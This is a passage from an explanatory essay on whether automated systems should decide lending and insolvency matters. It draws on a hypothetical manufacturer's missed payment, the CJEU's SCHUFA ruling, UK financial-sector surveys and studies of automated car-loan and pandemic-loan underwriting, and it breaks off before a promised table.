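# The ethics of letting automated systems make high-stakes economic decisions

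## What is being delegated, and what makes the stakes high?

Automated economic decision-making is the use of computer systems to decide, or help decide, who may borrow, on what terms, and what happens to a borrower who cannot pay. Loan officers, credit committees, judges and insolvency practitioners used to make these decisions. Handing one to a program is a form of delegation, which means having another person or a system make a decision or act on it on one's behalf. Many of these decisions are small, but some can end a firm or ruin a person. The ethical dispute is about whether it is responsible to let an automated system make these high-stakes decisions, and on what conditions.

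### A missed payment

A hypothetical manufacturer of steel fittings for farm machinery has 120 employees and, like most firms, runs on credit. It owes its bank €2.8 million, and the bank has first claim on the building and machines if the firm fails to pay. It also owes €1.7 million to suppliers and the tax office, who have no such security. This spring the firm's largest customer pays ninety days late, and the firm misses a loan instalment. The contract now allows the bank to end the loan. The bank's automated system has to renew the loan, offer new terms such as a longer schedule or a higher rate, or call the loan in, which means demanding the whole €2.8 million at once.

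The firm is in financial distress, the usual term for serious money trouble, but that does not necessarily make it insolvent. The World Bank's *A Toolkit for Corporate Workouts* (2022) defines a debtor as insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, when its debts exceed the value of its assets, or both, depending on the country's law. The manufacturer cannot pay the debts that fall due this month, so it is insolvent by the first test. Applying the second test requires valuing its assets, which can be done in two very different ways.

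The manufacturer's building, machines and stock would bring €3 million after costs if sold piece by piece. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Mattresses Floorboards and Concrete* treats this liquidation value as a floor, defining it as what comes in from closing the business and selling its assets, with nothing paid for the firm as a working whole. If the manufacturer keeps operating and its orders hold, its going-concern value is €6 million, because trained staff, customer relationships and a running production line earn more together than apart. The firm owes €4.5 million in total, so it is insolvent at its liquidation value but solvent at its going-concern value.

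A firm can be short of cash and still be worth saving. It pays for wages and steel every month, but its customers pay on their own schedules, so even a profitable order can leave the account empty for a quarter. That shortage ends when the customers pay. But a firm whose fittings cost more to make than anyone will pay for them loses more of its creditors' money every month it stays open. The bank cannot tell from a missed payment alone which kind of firm it has lent to. The World Bank considers both mistakes costly, because closing a viable firm destroys value and jobs, while keeping a hopeless one alive ties up credit that other firms could use. It says a good insolvency system distinguishes between the two. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, likewise says insolvency law should get the most value from the assets and strike a balance between liquidation and reorganisation.

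If the creditors are willing to wait, they can try a workout, in which they and the firm agree outside court to restructure its debts. They may first sign a standstill, a promise not to enforce their claims while they talk. In a reorganisation, a court supervises the restructuring and the firm continues afterwards. In some countries the court can bind creditors who rejected the plan. Liquidation ends the firm by selling its assets and paying creditors from the proceeds.

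Creditors have good reason to try the workout first. *Introducing the Corporate Restructuring Machine* (Eidenmüller and Mayer, 2025) cites studies that put the indirect costs of bankruptcy, such as the value a firm loses by entering and going through it, at 2 to 20% of the firm's prior value. For the manufacturer, that would be between €120,000 and €1.2 million. But a workout needs creditors' consent, and each creditor does best if the others make the concessions. Lawyers call this the holdout problem, and it prevents deals that would have left everyone better off.

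It also matters whose losses a system counts. Liquidation at €3 million repays the bank in full and leaves €200,000 for the other creditors, about 12 cents for each euro the firm owes them. Compared with a recovery, the other creditors lose €1.5 million and the owners another €1.5 million, while the bank loses nothing.

Recovery is uncertain. Suppose that if it fails, another year of losses will leave assets worth only €2 million. With a chance of recovery p, waiting is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) million euros to the creditors and owners taken together, which is more than €3 million today whenever p is above 25%. The bank, however, can have €2.8 million now. If it waits a year at 5% interest, it gets €2.94 million if the firm recovers and €2 million if it doesn't, so waiting pays only if p is above roughly 85%. The threshold is higher still if the bank could earn interest elsewhere. Anywhere between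 25% and 85%, calling in the loan benefits the bank at the expense of the claimants as a group, even without counting the jobs. New terms can narrow the gap, because a higher rate or a share of the firm pays the bank for waiting. Still, a program or a loan officer instructed to protect the bank's recoveries could close this firm without making any error by that measure.

### Advising, deciding and acting

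The bank can delegate this decision to different degrees. At the weakest, the system advises calling in the debt and a loan officer decides. At the next, the system decides and the officer writes the letter. At the strongest, the system decides, sends the demand and closes the overdraft without anyone's involvement. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) similarly distinguishes between delegating the thinking, the execution, or both. Delegating execution as well as the decision mostly removes the time between the decision and the letter, perhaps an afternoon, in which somebody might notice that the late customer has paid.

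How much power a system has doesn't depend on how it works. The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as calling in a loan if a payment is more than thirty days late and the borrower's debt exceeds four times its annual earnings. Anyone can read this rule, but it treats a borrower whose customer paid late the same as one whose product is failing, unless the rule's author anticipated the difference.

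A predictive model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as default, from past cases. Credit agencies began to score consumers statistically in the second half of the twentieth century. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, examined one such score from the German agency SCHUFA. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out the assumption behind the score, which is that a person's behaviour can be predicted from the past behaviour of people with comparable characteristics. The score therefore primarily describes the group. A model may estimate that the manufacturer has an 18% chance of default, but someone still has to choose the cut-off above which the bank calls in a loan, and that choice depends on whose losses count.

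An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes a series of actions with little supervision. It could read the manufacturer's accounts, write to the customer whose payment is late, draft new terms and negotiate them with the suppliers. It could therefore find out why the payment failed, which a rule or a score computed from last year's accounts cannot do. It can also misread an invoice date early on and base ten further steps on the mistake.

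Even a crude automated system can be given the power to act. Eidenmüller and Mayer describe a chatbot that Walmart began using in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. It followed scripts with a short list of permitted trades, and it reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers who took part. A far more capable system might only write memos for a credit committee.

### When advice settles the matter

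The loan officer with "call in" on her screen formally makes the decision, but that can mean little in practice. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who rates job applicants with software whose limits nobody has properly explained to her. Nobody has ordered her to obey it, but her managers encourage her to use it and she is short of time, so she ends up relying on it in every case, including cases it does not suit. Such advice is a decision in effect, because people follow it so regularly that the advice, rather than the nominal decision-maker, determines the outcome.

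The SCHUFA case turned on whether producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU looked at what happened in practice. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

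The judges' reasoning was partly practical. If they had ruled otherwise, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not taken, and the bank could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know. The protection covers only natural persons, meaning human beings, so the manufacturer, as a company, could not invoke the ruling against its bank.

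*To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the same score can be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but only information at a bank that weighs it with other factors. The agency that produces the score may not know in advance how a client will use it.

An officer can study every file, decide each case herself, and still agree with a good system 95 times in 100, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the system is making the decisions. A better test is whether she would have followed the opposite advice on the same file, because in that case the system is making the decision.

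For similar reasons, Loi and Spielkamp do not limit their concern to "full" automation. They argue that software that only calculates risk scores in criminal justice may deserve more scrutiny than a program that translates foreign company news with no human involved, because errors in the risk scores can do more harm to people.

### Four measures of the stakes

A decision is high-stakes if its errors are severe, hard to reverse, or fall on people who did not choose the risk. The table assesses wrongful refusals and closures in ordinary cases on four measures: how severe the error is, how hard it is to reverse, who bears the loss, and whether that person agreed to the risk. The last two are separate because people who bear a loss have sometimes agreed to the risk.

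| Decision | Severity of an error | Reversibility | Who bears the loss | Did they accept the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused credit card | Usually inconvenience or dearer credit | High: apply elsewhere or later | The applicant | Largely: refusal is a known possibility |
| Refused mortgage | A lost home purchase, perhaps years more of renting | Partial: another loan may come, but that house has gone | The applicant and the household | The applicant did; children did not |
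| Called-in business loan | Possible insolvency | High for a few days, then falling fast | Owners, staff, suppliers | Owners signed the contract; suppliers chose to give credit; staff had little say |
| Liquidation | The end of the firm and its jobs | Almost none after the assets are sold | Unsecured creditors, owners, staff, sometimes a town | Some creditors did; most others did not |

A credit card refusal is usually harmless, but the option to "apply elsewhere" only helps if other lenders judge differently. If they all buy the same score, a mistake in it affects the applicant at every bank. European data protection law sets a lower bar than the table suggests. It restricts automated decisions with legal "or similarly significant" effects, and lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

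Mistaken approvals also harm people. A family given a mortgage it cannot afford may lose its home, which is worse than never having bought it. If a lender renews a loan to a manufacturer that cannot recover, the manufacturer can keep buying steel on credit from suppliers who will never be paid.

The people affected also differ in how far they accepted the risk. The owners agreed to terms that let the bank call in the loan. A supplier who sells on credit can charge more to cover the risk or demand cash. A machinist at the firm knew that jobs can end, but she had no part in the loan contract and no way to get higher wages in return for the risk it created. An owner who personally guaranteed the debts can face the consequences for years after the firm closes. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the SCHUFA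 rulings, describes a discharge from remaining debts as of "existential importance" to the debtor, because it is meant to let her re-enter economic life.

### Harm on both sides

Suppose the bank's system calls in the loan and is wrong. A hundred and twenty people lose their jobs because a program placed their employer in a group of firms that mostly failed. Nobody at the bank considered this firm or heard the owner explain about the late-paying customer, and there may be no one whom the workers can fairly blame. The system errs less often than loan officers do, but that does not help them. One can hold that people with this much to lose are owed the attention of someone who understands what the loss would mean and has to face them afterwards, however accurate the system is.

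If the bank refuses to delegate, the file waits for a person who may be tired, badly informed, or more lenient with owners who remind him of himself. Eidenmüller and Mayer argue that decisions in workouts are especially prone to human error and bias, and that anger and quarrels over fairness spoil deals. They rely more on general research into human judgement than on measurements of workouts, so their evidence points to a likely problem but doesn't show how large it is. Going to court has drawbacks too. In a crisis, according to the World Bank's *Shielding distressed businesses from unpredictable and devastating financial events*, court procedures tend to be slow and expensive, and a court reorganisation can itself reduce what the company is worth.

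Some evidence suggests that the insolvency process matters, not just the firm. In *Debt Enforcement around the World*, Djankov, Hart and colleagues (2008) asked insolvency practitioners in 88 countries what would happen to an identical hotel about to default on its debt. The hotel was worth more as a going concern than in pieces (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Debt Enforcement around the World*, 2009). Djankov and colleagues used the time, the cost and the likely fate of the assets to measure each country's efficiency, which correlated strongly with income per head. Because the hotel was the same in every country, its quality cannot explain the differences in efficiency, although the answers were experts' accounts of a hypothetical case, not records of real ones.

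Smaller firms may get no real decision. UNCITRAL notes that creditors of micro and small enterprises are often disengaged because they expect the return from helping to be too small to justify the effort. A bakery with four employees can therefore fail without anyone asking whether it was viable. An automated system that examines a file for a few cents could change that, but under a ban on delegation such firms could still fail without being assessed.

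Refusing to delegate decisions to automated systems also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. A borrower turned away by a prejudiced loan officer may never learn why. Deciding whether to delegate is hardest when a system would close fewer viable firms than the bank's own staff do, but nobody at the bank could explain its mistakes to the people who lost their jobs.

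## Which of these decisions do automated systems already make?

Automated systems already grant and refuse consumer credit and small-business loans, often without anyone reading the application. For larger borrowers, they mostly advise the people who decide, and people still make the formal decision to close a firm. The table lists decisions roughly from most to least automated. Negotiation doesn't fit this order because some systems bargain with suppliers on their own, while people still handle talks among creditors.

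| Decision | In use now | What the system does | Only proposed, tested or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Scores with cut-offs | Decides and acts; people take unclear cases | – |
| Small-business credit | Fully automated lending at some online banks | Decides and acts | Wider use at ordinary banks |
| Corporate lending | Risk ratings, draft memos, suggested terms | Advises, sometimes decides in effect | Autonomous credit decisions at scale |
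| Detection of distress | Default models, alerts | Advises | CovenantAI, a research model |
| Negotiation | Scripted bargaining with suppliers | Decides and acts within set limits | Automated workouts among many creditors |
| Insolvency cases | Case management, document search, claims checks | Advises and does clerical work | Forecasts of how a court will value a firm |
| Board decisions | A handful of AI "members" and observers | Advises; one reportedly votes | – |

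### What financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Some of the others were semi-autonomous, meaning the system decides routine cases and leaves critical or ambiguous ones to people.

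The 2% is a share of AI uses, not of decisions. The median large UK bank in the survey had 39 AI uses. If one of them approved credit cards without review, it would account for less than 3% of the bank's uses but could make most of the bank's decisions about customers. Firms may also leave their oldest scoring systems out of the count because they don't think of them as AI.

The Bank of England published a successor, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. 46% let agents act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy.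 No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 can't show whether anything changed, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second a share of firms. The second also covers only agents, so it excludes a predictive model that approves loans online. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Those firms vary enormously in size. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those rated most important, so a practice at only two firms could affect very few customers or a great many.

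### Consumer credit

When someone applies online for a credit card, the lender's system typically fetches a score from a credit agency, adds what the lender already knows and compares the estimated risk with its cut-offs. A lender might approve everyone with less than a 3% chance of default, refuse everyone above 10% and send the rest to a credit officer. Of 1,000 applicants, the system might approve 700, refuse 200 and leave 100 for the officer. It opens the accounts and sends the refusals itself, so it both makes and carries out the decision for 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The lender can change how many applicants reach a person by moving either cut-off.

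Lenders were doing this long before language models existed (Sisodia, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*), and they are still adopting newer methods. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey that included 352 financial firms around the world. Of those that answered the question, 54% used AI in credit risk and underwriting, which means assessing whether to lend and on what terms. Only 26% had fully deployed it, and the other 28% were still piloting or developing it. These figures also cover business loans, and they don't show whether the model makes the decision or only informs an officer. In practice the two can be equivalent, as they were in the SCHUFA case.

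### A small-business loan from application to payout

Assessing a market stall's loan application by hand takes bank staff hours, and the loan earns very little interest. MYbank, a Chinese online bank that the payments company Ant Group helped to found in 2015, automated this work. It calls its process "310": three minutes to apply, one second to decide, and zero human involvement.

The stallholder applies on her phone. She doesn't have to send in accounts, because many of her customers pay her through Ant's payment app, Alipay, and the bank can use those records with her consent. The bank's models estimate from her sales and payment history how likely she is to repay, and its system uses that estimate to approve or reject her application and to set a credit limit and an interest rate. She accepts the terms on the screen and the money arrives in her account, without anyone at the bank having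 looked at her business. The bank's staff made their choices earlier, for all applicants, when they built the models and decided how much risk to accept.

Small loans suit automated decisions because the lender can absorb a mistake on any one of them. The manufacturer from the previous section owes its bank €2.8 million, enough to fund 560 loans of €5,000. A bad decision on one of those smaller loans costs the lender at most €5,000 plus interest, and the lender can soon tell from thousands of short loans whether the model is working. But a refusal that barely affects the bank's results may decide whether the stallholder, who has only one stall, can buy stock for the season.

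In a contribution to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report, the Arab Monetary Fund argues that new sources of data can open credit to small and informal businesses without a conventional credit history. It also argues that models perform worse, and are more likely to exclude people, where the data are incomplete. A stallholder whose customers pay in cash may look riskier than her neighbour simply because the bank has fewer records of her sales.

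### The corporate credit file

Loans to larger companies usually go to a credit committee, a group of senior bankers who read a memo and vote. The committee still meets, but Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how AI tools may do much of the work beforehand. The tools copy the borrower's accounts into the bank's standard format, compare the firm with others, give it a risk rating and draft the memo. They can also influence the price of the loan, the collateral, how often the bank checks on the borrower, and how the bank handles the loan if the borrower gets into trouble.

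Covenants show how an early step can affect the rest. A covenant is a promise in the loan contract, such as keeping debts below a certain multiple of earnings, and breaking it usually gives the lender new rights. Suppose the manufacturer must keep its total debts below four times its annual earnings. It owes €4.5 million and earns €1.2 million, a ratio of 3.75, so it complies. Then a tool wrongly records the large customer's late payment as a cancelled order and lowers the earnings figure to €1 million. The ratio rises to 4.5, the draft memo reports a breach, the risk rating falls and the suggested strategy changes from "extend" to "exit". The committee's members still vote freely, but they may spend their hour on how to exit because of the tool's error.

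Banks can end up letting an automated tool make credit decisions in effect without choosing to. Legal 500 describes a scenario in which a bank buys a tool to copy figures from accounts. The tool starts flagging borrowers close to breaching a covenant, then drafts parts of the credit memo, and portfolio managers come to rely on its warnings. Eventually risk ratings move with its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for its new role. The scenario comes from lawyers' commentary without figures, so it shows how this could plausibly happen but not how many banks it has happened to.

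Supervisors have updated their guidance for only some of these systems. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed for fifteen years, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Legal 500 warns banks against treating the exclusion as an exemption, because other rules on sound lending and outside suppliers can still apply.

### Spotting distress

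After making a loan, a bank wants to know early if the borrower is failing. Eidenmüller and Mayer (2026), in *The Corporate Restructuring Machine*, note that several models for predicting financial distress or bankruptcy are already on the market. These models typically use measures such as cash flow, profitability, debt and company size. They produce a probability or a warning, and a person decides what to do with it.

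CovenantAI, which Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff describe in an unpublished paper, looks for breached covenants in the reports that companies with publicly traded securities in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A breach may appear in the middle of a long document, and searching for words such as "covenant" and "violation" also turns up companies that deny a breach or only warn of one. CovenantAI identified reported breaches in filings from 1996 to 2022 more accurately than existing text searches did.

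Eidenmüller and Mayer suggest that models like CovenantAI could flag imminent distress and prompt a restructuring at a better time. This would be valuable because owners of a failing firm may gamble with what is left of the creditors' money. But finding breaches in past filings is easier than predicting the next one. The model can find a breach only after the company has reported it, and the lender may already know by then. A privately owned firm like the manufacturer may not file such reports at all. CovenantAI is a research model, and its results don't show that lenders use it to make decisions.

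Monitoring tools inside banks can react sooner because they continuously scan a borrower's cash position, lawsuits and changes of management. An alert doesn't call in a loan, but it does leave a dated record that the bank was warned, which may matter later in court. Legal 500 adds that managers who get too many false alarms can learn to ignore the serious ones.

### Bargaining with suppliers and creditors

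Walmart gave a chatbot built by the Californian company Pactum the authority to negotiate a narrow set of contract terms with suppliers. In a trial, it renegotiated 89 of the retailer's more than 100,000 supplier contracts. It asked suppliers to give Walmart a discount for early payment or more time to pay. In return, it could offer them 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart could previously do at once. It also offered some suppliers a chance to sell more.

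If all 89 suppliers took part, the 64% of participants that reached a deal with the system would be about 57. According to Eidenmüller and Mayer, Walmart reported average savings of 1.5% on the spending it renegotiated, or $15,000 on $1 million of purchases, and payment terms that lengthened to an average of 35 days. Longer terms let the buyer keep its cash for longer while the supplier still has wages to pay. A system that secures them for a large customer can contribute to the sort of cash shortage that got the manufacturer into trouble.

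The suppliers could refuse, and each negotiation involved two parties and a short list of terms. A workout is much harder because it has to overcome the holdout problem among many creditors. Technology companies offer or have demonstrated some of the tools that could help. In November 2023 the British company Luminance showed its software negotiating a confidentiality agreement between two parties without human involvement. Another service, TheMediator.AI, questions each side privately and proposes a settlement that either side can reject. Eidenmüller and Mayer knew of no existing platform that combines such tools for workouts, but they propose one.

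### Running an insolvency case

Formal insolvencies involve a lot of paperwork, and software now helps handle it. Stretto, which provides services for US bankruptcies, introduced an AI platform for managing cases and communications in January 2025, and other tools help creditors search and summarise the documents. Lawyers can also buy software that predicts court decisions. Eidenmüller and Mayer expect similar models to forecast how a bankruptcy court will value claims and companies.

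These systems advise or do clerical work, while judges and insolvency practitioners decide. The clerical work still affects who gets paid. In the manufacturer's liquidation, unsecured creditors would receive about 12 cents per euro. If a checking tool accepts a €4,000 invoice as a claim for €40,000, that supplier receives about €4,000 too much, and the money comes from the other unsecured creditors. Someone can correct the error until the payments go out. A mistaken sale of the production line would be much harder to undo, and none of these tools has the authority to order one.

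### AI systems on company boards

Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds many of Kazakhstan's largest state companies, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. Earlier systems had less formal power. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, presented a program named VITAL as a board member in 2014, but the law did not recognise it as a director and the firm treated it as an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC gave its system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer's seat.

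SKAI has one vote among several, so it can decide a matter only when the human directors are evenly split. The legal force of its vote is also uncertain. Company law in many countries allows only natural persons to be directors, and under such a law the other directors could disregard a machine's vote. But if they regularly changed their own votes to match SKAI's recommendations, it would in effect be making decisions, whether or not it had a seat.

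### Where institutions stop

Many banks expect to automate more of these decisions. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI systems to banks, helped produce the survey, and the leaders' expectations are not commitments. In the same survey, 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off a model that crosses preset limits.

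For now, institutions give systems the most authority where each decision is small, repeated often and easy to check afterwards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance likewise finds AI concentrated in work with established benefits and a limited risk of error. Much of this practice fits a rule Sisodia proposes, which lets a system act within limits if a mistake is minor and reversible and someone can verify the result independently. The rule reserves for people the decisions that are serious, hard to reverse and hard to verify.

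Caution about harm is only one explanation for the pattern. Large restructurings are rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and a bank saves little by automating a meeting it holds twice a month. A bank may also want a named person to answer to its regulator. If these are the main reasons, better models and cheaper agents could lead banks to automate more of these decisions without anyone reconsidering what borrowers are owed.

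Institutions also judge the stakes from their own point of view. When the Bank of England asked firms in 2024 to rate the importance of their AI uses, its criteria included the money exposed, the number of customers involved and the effect on the firm's own solvency and results. The firms rated 62% of uses as low and 16% as high. Under such criteria, a €2.8 million loan goes to a committee, while refusing a stallholder a small loan counts as a minor decision even if she loses her business as a result. Lenders stop delegating at the loan size where a mistake would be expensive for them, which may be well above the size at which a mistake can ruin an applicant.

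## Do automated systems make better lending decisions than people?

On small, frequent loans, automated systems have mostly matched or beaten human loan officers on the measures researchers chose. But a system that does better on one measure can do worse on another. It can reduce defaults and raise the lender's profits while charging borrowers more, or reach more small firms while letting more suspicious applications through. The best evidence comes from car loans, mortgages and pandemic aid, which have little in common with the €2.8 million decision about the steel-fittings manufacturer.

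### From an application to a probability

Suppose a stallholder applies for a loan of €5,000. The lender has records of thousands of earlier loans, showing what it knew about each borrower at the start and whether that borrower later defaulted. It first has to define default. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020), a study of 9.4 million US mortgages, counted a loan as defaulted if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within three years.

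The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each fact about the borrower a weight. A program picks the weights that best fit the old loans. In a made-up example, the model starts at −2.1, adds 0.7 for each payment missed in the past year, subtracts 0.2 for each year in business, and adds the applicant's debt as a share of her yearly income. The stallholder has missed one payment, has traded for four years and owes half a year's income. Her total, z, is −2.1 + 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −1.7. A standard formula converts it into a probability of default:

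p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the stallholder, p is about 15%. Without the missed payment it would be about 8%.

Fixed weights make it fairly easy to see how much each fact matters. Koide (2022) explains in *AI for good* that machine-learning models can also find combinations of facts that matter. For example, a missed payment might be a bad sign in a business that opened last year but mean almost nothing in one that has traded for twenty years. A decision tree captures this by checking one fact after another, such as whether the business is under two years old and then whether it has missed a payment. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

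The lender then tests the model on loans it held back. Fuster and colleagues built their models on 70% of their mortgages and tested them on the other 30%. The lender can check whether the probabilities are right on average, meaning that about 15 of every 100 applicants with a 15% estimate default. It can also measure how often the model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Researchers call this figure the AUC, and guessing scores 50%. In the mortgage data, a flexible version of logistic regression scored 85.7% and a random forest scored 86.3%.

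Neither check identifies which 15 of the 100 will default, so the lender still has to decide what to do with all of them.

### Whose errors the cut-off counts

Say the lender charges 12% interest for a year, pays 4% for the money it lends, and recovers 40% of the loan if the borrower defaults. A repaid loan of €5,000 then earns it €400, and a default costs it €3,200. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 400(1 − p) = 3,200p, which gives p = 11.1%. The stallholder's probability of default is higher than that, so the lender refuses her, but it would have given her the loan if she had missed one fewer payment.

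A lender could charge a riskier borrower a higher interest rate, but higher instalments also make default more likely. Fuster and colleagues include this effect in their model of a competitive mortgage market, where a lender refuses a borrower only if no feasible interest rate would cover the expected losses.

The table applies the example to 1,000 applicants for the same loan.

| Estimated chance of default | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Lender's result if it approves them all |
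|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 588 | 12 | +€196,800 |
| 8% | 200 | 184 | 16 | +€22,400 |
| 15% | 120 | 102 | 18 | −€16,800 |
| 40% | 80 | 48 | 32 | −€83,200 |

With a cut-off at 11.1%, the lender refuses 200 people, of whom 150 would have repaid. Every probability in the model's table is correct. The lender refuses this many because it weighs one unpaid loan as heavily as eight wrongly refused borrowers.

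Moving the cut-off to 20% would give loans to 102 more people who would repay them, and would cost the lender €16,800. It would also leave 18 more people with a debt they can't pay, which harms them as well as the lender. A development bank or a government guarantee scheme might accept that exchange, but a commercial lender would not. When a stallholder loses her season because she couldn't buy stock, the commercial lender counts only the €400 of profit it missed.

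A more accurate model would reduce the conflict by separating more of the 102 from the 18. But as long as uncertainty remains, someone has to choose between the two kinds of error, and measuring accuracy can't settle that choice. Counting correct decisions doesn't settle it either, because a lender that approved all 1,000 applicants would be right about 922 of them and would still lend to all 78 who default.

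### More profit on car loans

Lenders' gains from automated credit scoring are well established. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) estimated in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that it raised profits at a large US car-finance company by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and the rest from offering more generous loans to safer ones.

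In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) later compared human and automated underwriting at a top-ten US car lender, which launched an automated system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships were randomly assigned to either the system or a human underwriter, and they resulted in about 140,000 loans. Random assignment meant that the system could not get better results simply by receiving safer applicants.

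Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and loans underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 6.8%. This implies that nearly one in four of the loans underwritten by people defaulted.

In this experiment, the machine's decisions were better mostly for the lender. Fewer defaults help borrowers too, since a default can cost them the car. But the machine charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, or about $66 more in the first year on a $15,000 loan. The experiment measured profit and default only on loans the lender funded, so it can't show whether the machine wrongly refused fewer people.

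The human underwriters did worse partly because they had a conflict of interest. The lender bid against other firms for each loan, and it restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win auctions could offer risky borrowers attractive rates on loans just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's had a default rate after three years that was 8 percentage points (38%) lower. The lender might achieve some of this gain without automating the decisions, by changing the rule or what underwriters gain from winning.

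According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This goes against the common view that machines should handle the routine cases and people the hard ones.

Jansen and colleagues used "complex" narrowly, however, to mean loans for which a statistical forecast of default was likely to be far off. These were still among thousands of car loans described by the same few dozen kinds of facts. The underwriters' work was also standardised, because the lender gave them simplified guidelines for valuing credit scores, income and other risk factors. The result shows that a machine beat people at this standardised job, but it is weaker evidence about a banker who visits a factory to assess a business loan.

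### Wider access and weaker checks

During the COVID-19 pandemic the US government paid private lenders to distribute more than $800 billion to small firms through the Paycheck Protection Program. It guaranteed every loan in full and set each loan's size as a fixed share of payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to predict default, but they had far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve first.

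*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) used this setting to study the automation of paperwork, such as checking a firm's payroll. It estimated business owners' race from names and locations for 4.2 million loans. Highly automated online lenders (fintechs) made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. That gap alone is weak evidence of automation's effect, since fintechs may have attracted different applicants.

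Two further comparisons deal with this problem. Some small banks automated their loan processing partway through the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The rise was still 4.3 points after Howell and colleagues accounted for the firms' size, location and type. They also examined about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had routed almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 points less likely than otherwise similar firms to get the loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at fintechs.

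Howell and colleagues give three reasons. Automation makes small loans cheaper to process, online lenders can serve areas with few bank branches, and software leaves staff less room to favour some applicants. The third reason fits their finding that automation made a larger difference in places with more racial hostility. Howell and colleagues disclose that one of them works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

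The same program gives reasons for caution. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) searched the loans for warning signs such as unregistered businesses, several firms at one home address and implausibly high pay per employee, and found them consistently concentrated in certain fintech lenders. According to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, 12% of all loans and 23% of fintech loans had at least one sign of misreporting.

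A warning sign isn't proof of fraud, and Howell and colleagues find that differences in fraud cannot fully explain their results. Automation also doesn't have to lead to fraud. Square and Intuit, both technology companies, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, according to FA Magazine's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. A lender that earned a fee for each loan and lost nothing on a bad one had little reason to pay for careful checks, whether software or staff made the decision. The automated lenders did better at providing access to loans, but some of them did much worse at getting public money to real firms.

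### Who gains from a more accurate model

Many lenders already use a scoring model, so in practice they are choosing between an old model and a new one. Fuster and colleagues show that a more accurate model necessarily leaves some borrowers worse off. Suppose the old model gives two borrowers each a 5% chance of default, and the new one gives the first 3% and the second 7%. The average hasn't changed, but the first borrower now gets a cheaper loan, and the second pays more or gets no loan.

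If one group's incomes and credit scores vary more widely than another's, a flexible model can put more of that group at the extremes even when both groups have the same average. Fuster and colleagues estimated what would happen to US borrowers if competing mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with a random forest. Neither model used race. The table gives each group's approval rate and how many percentage points its average interest rate would be above or below the market average.

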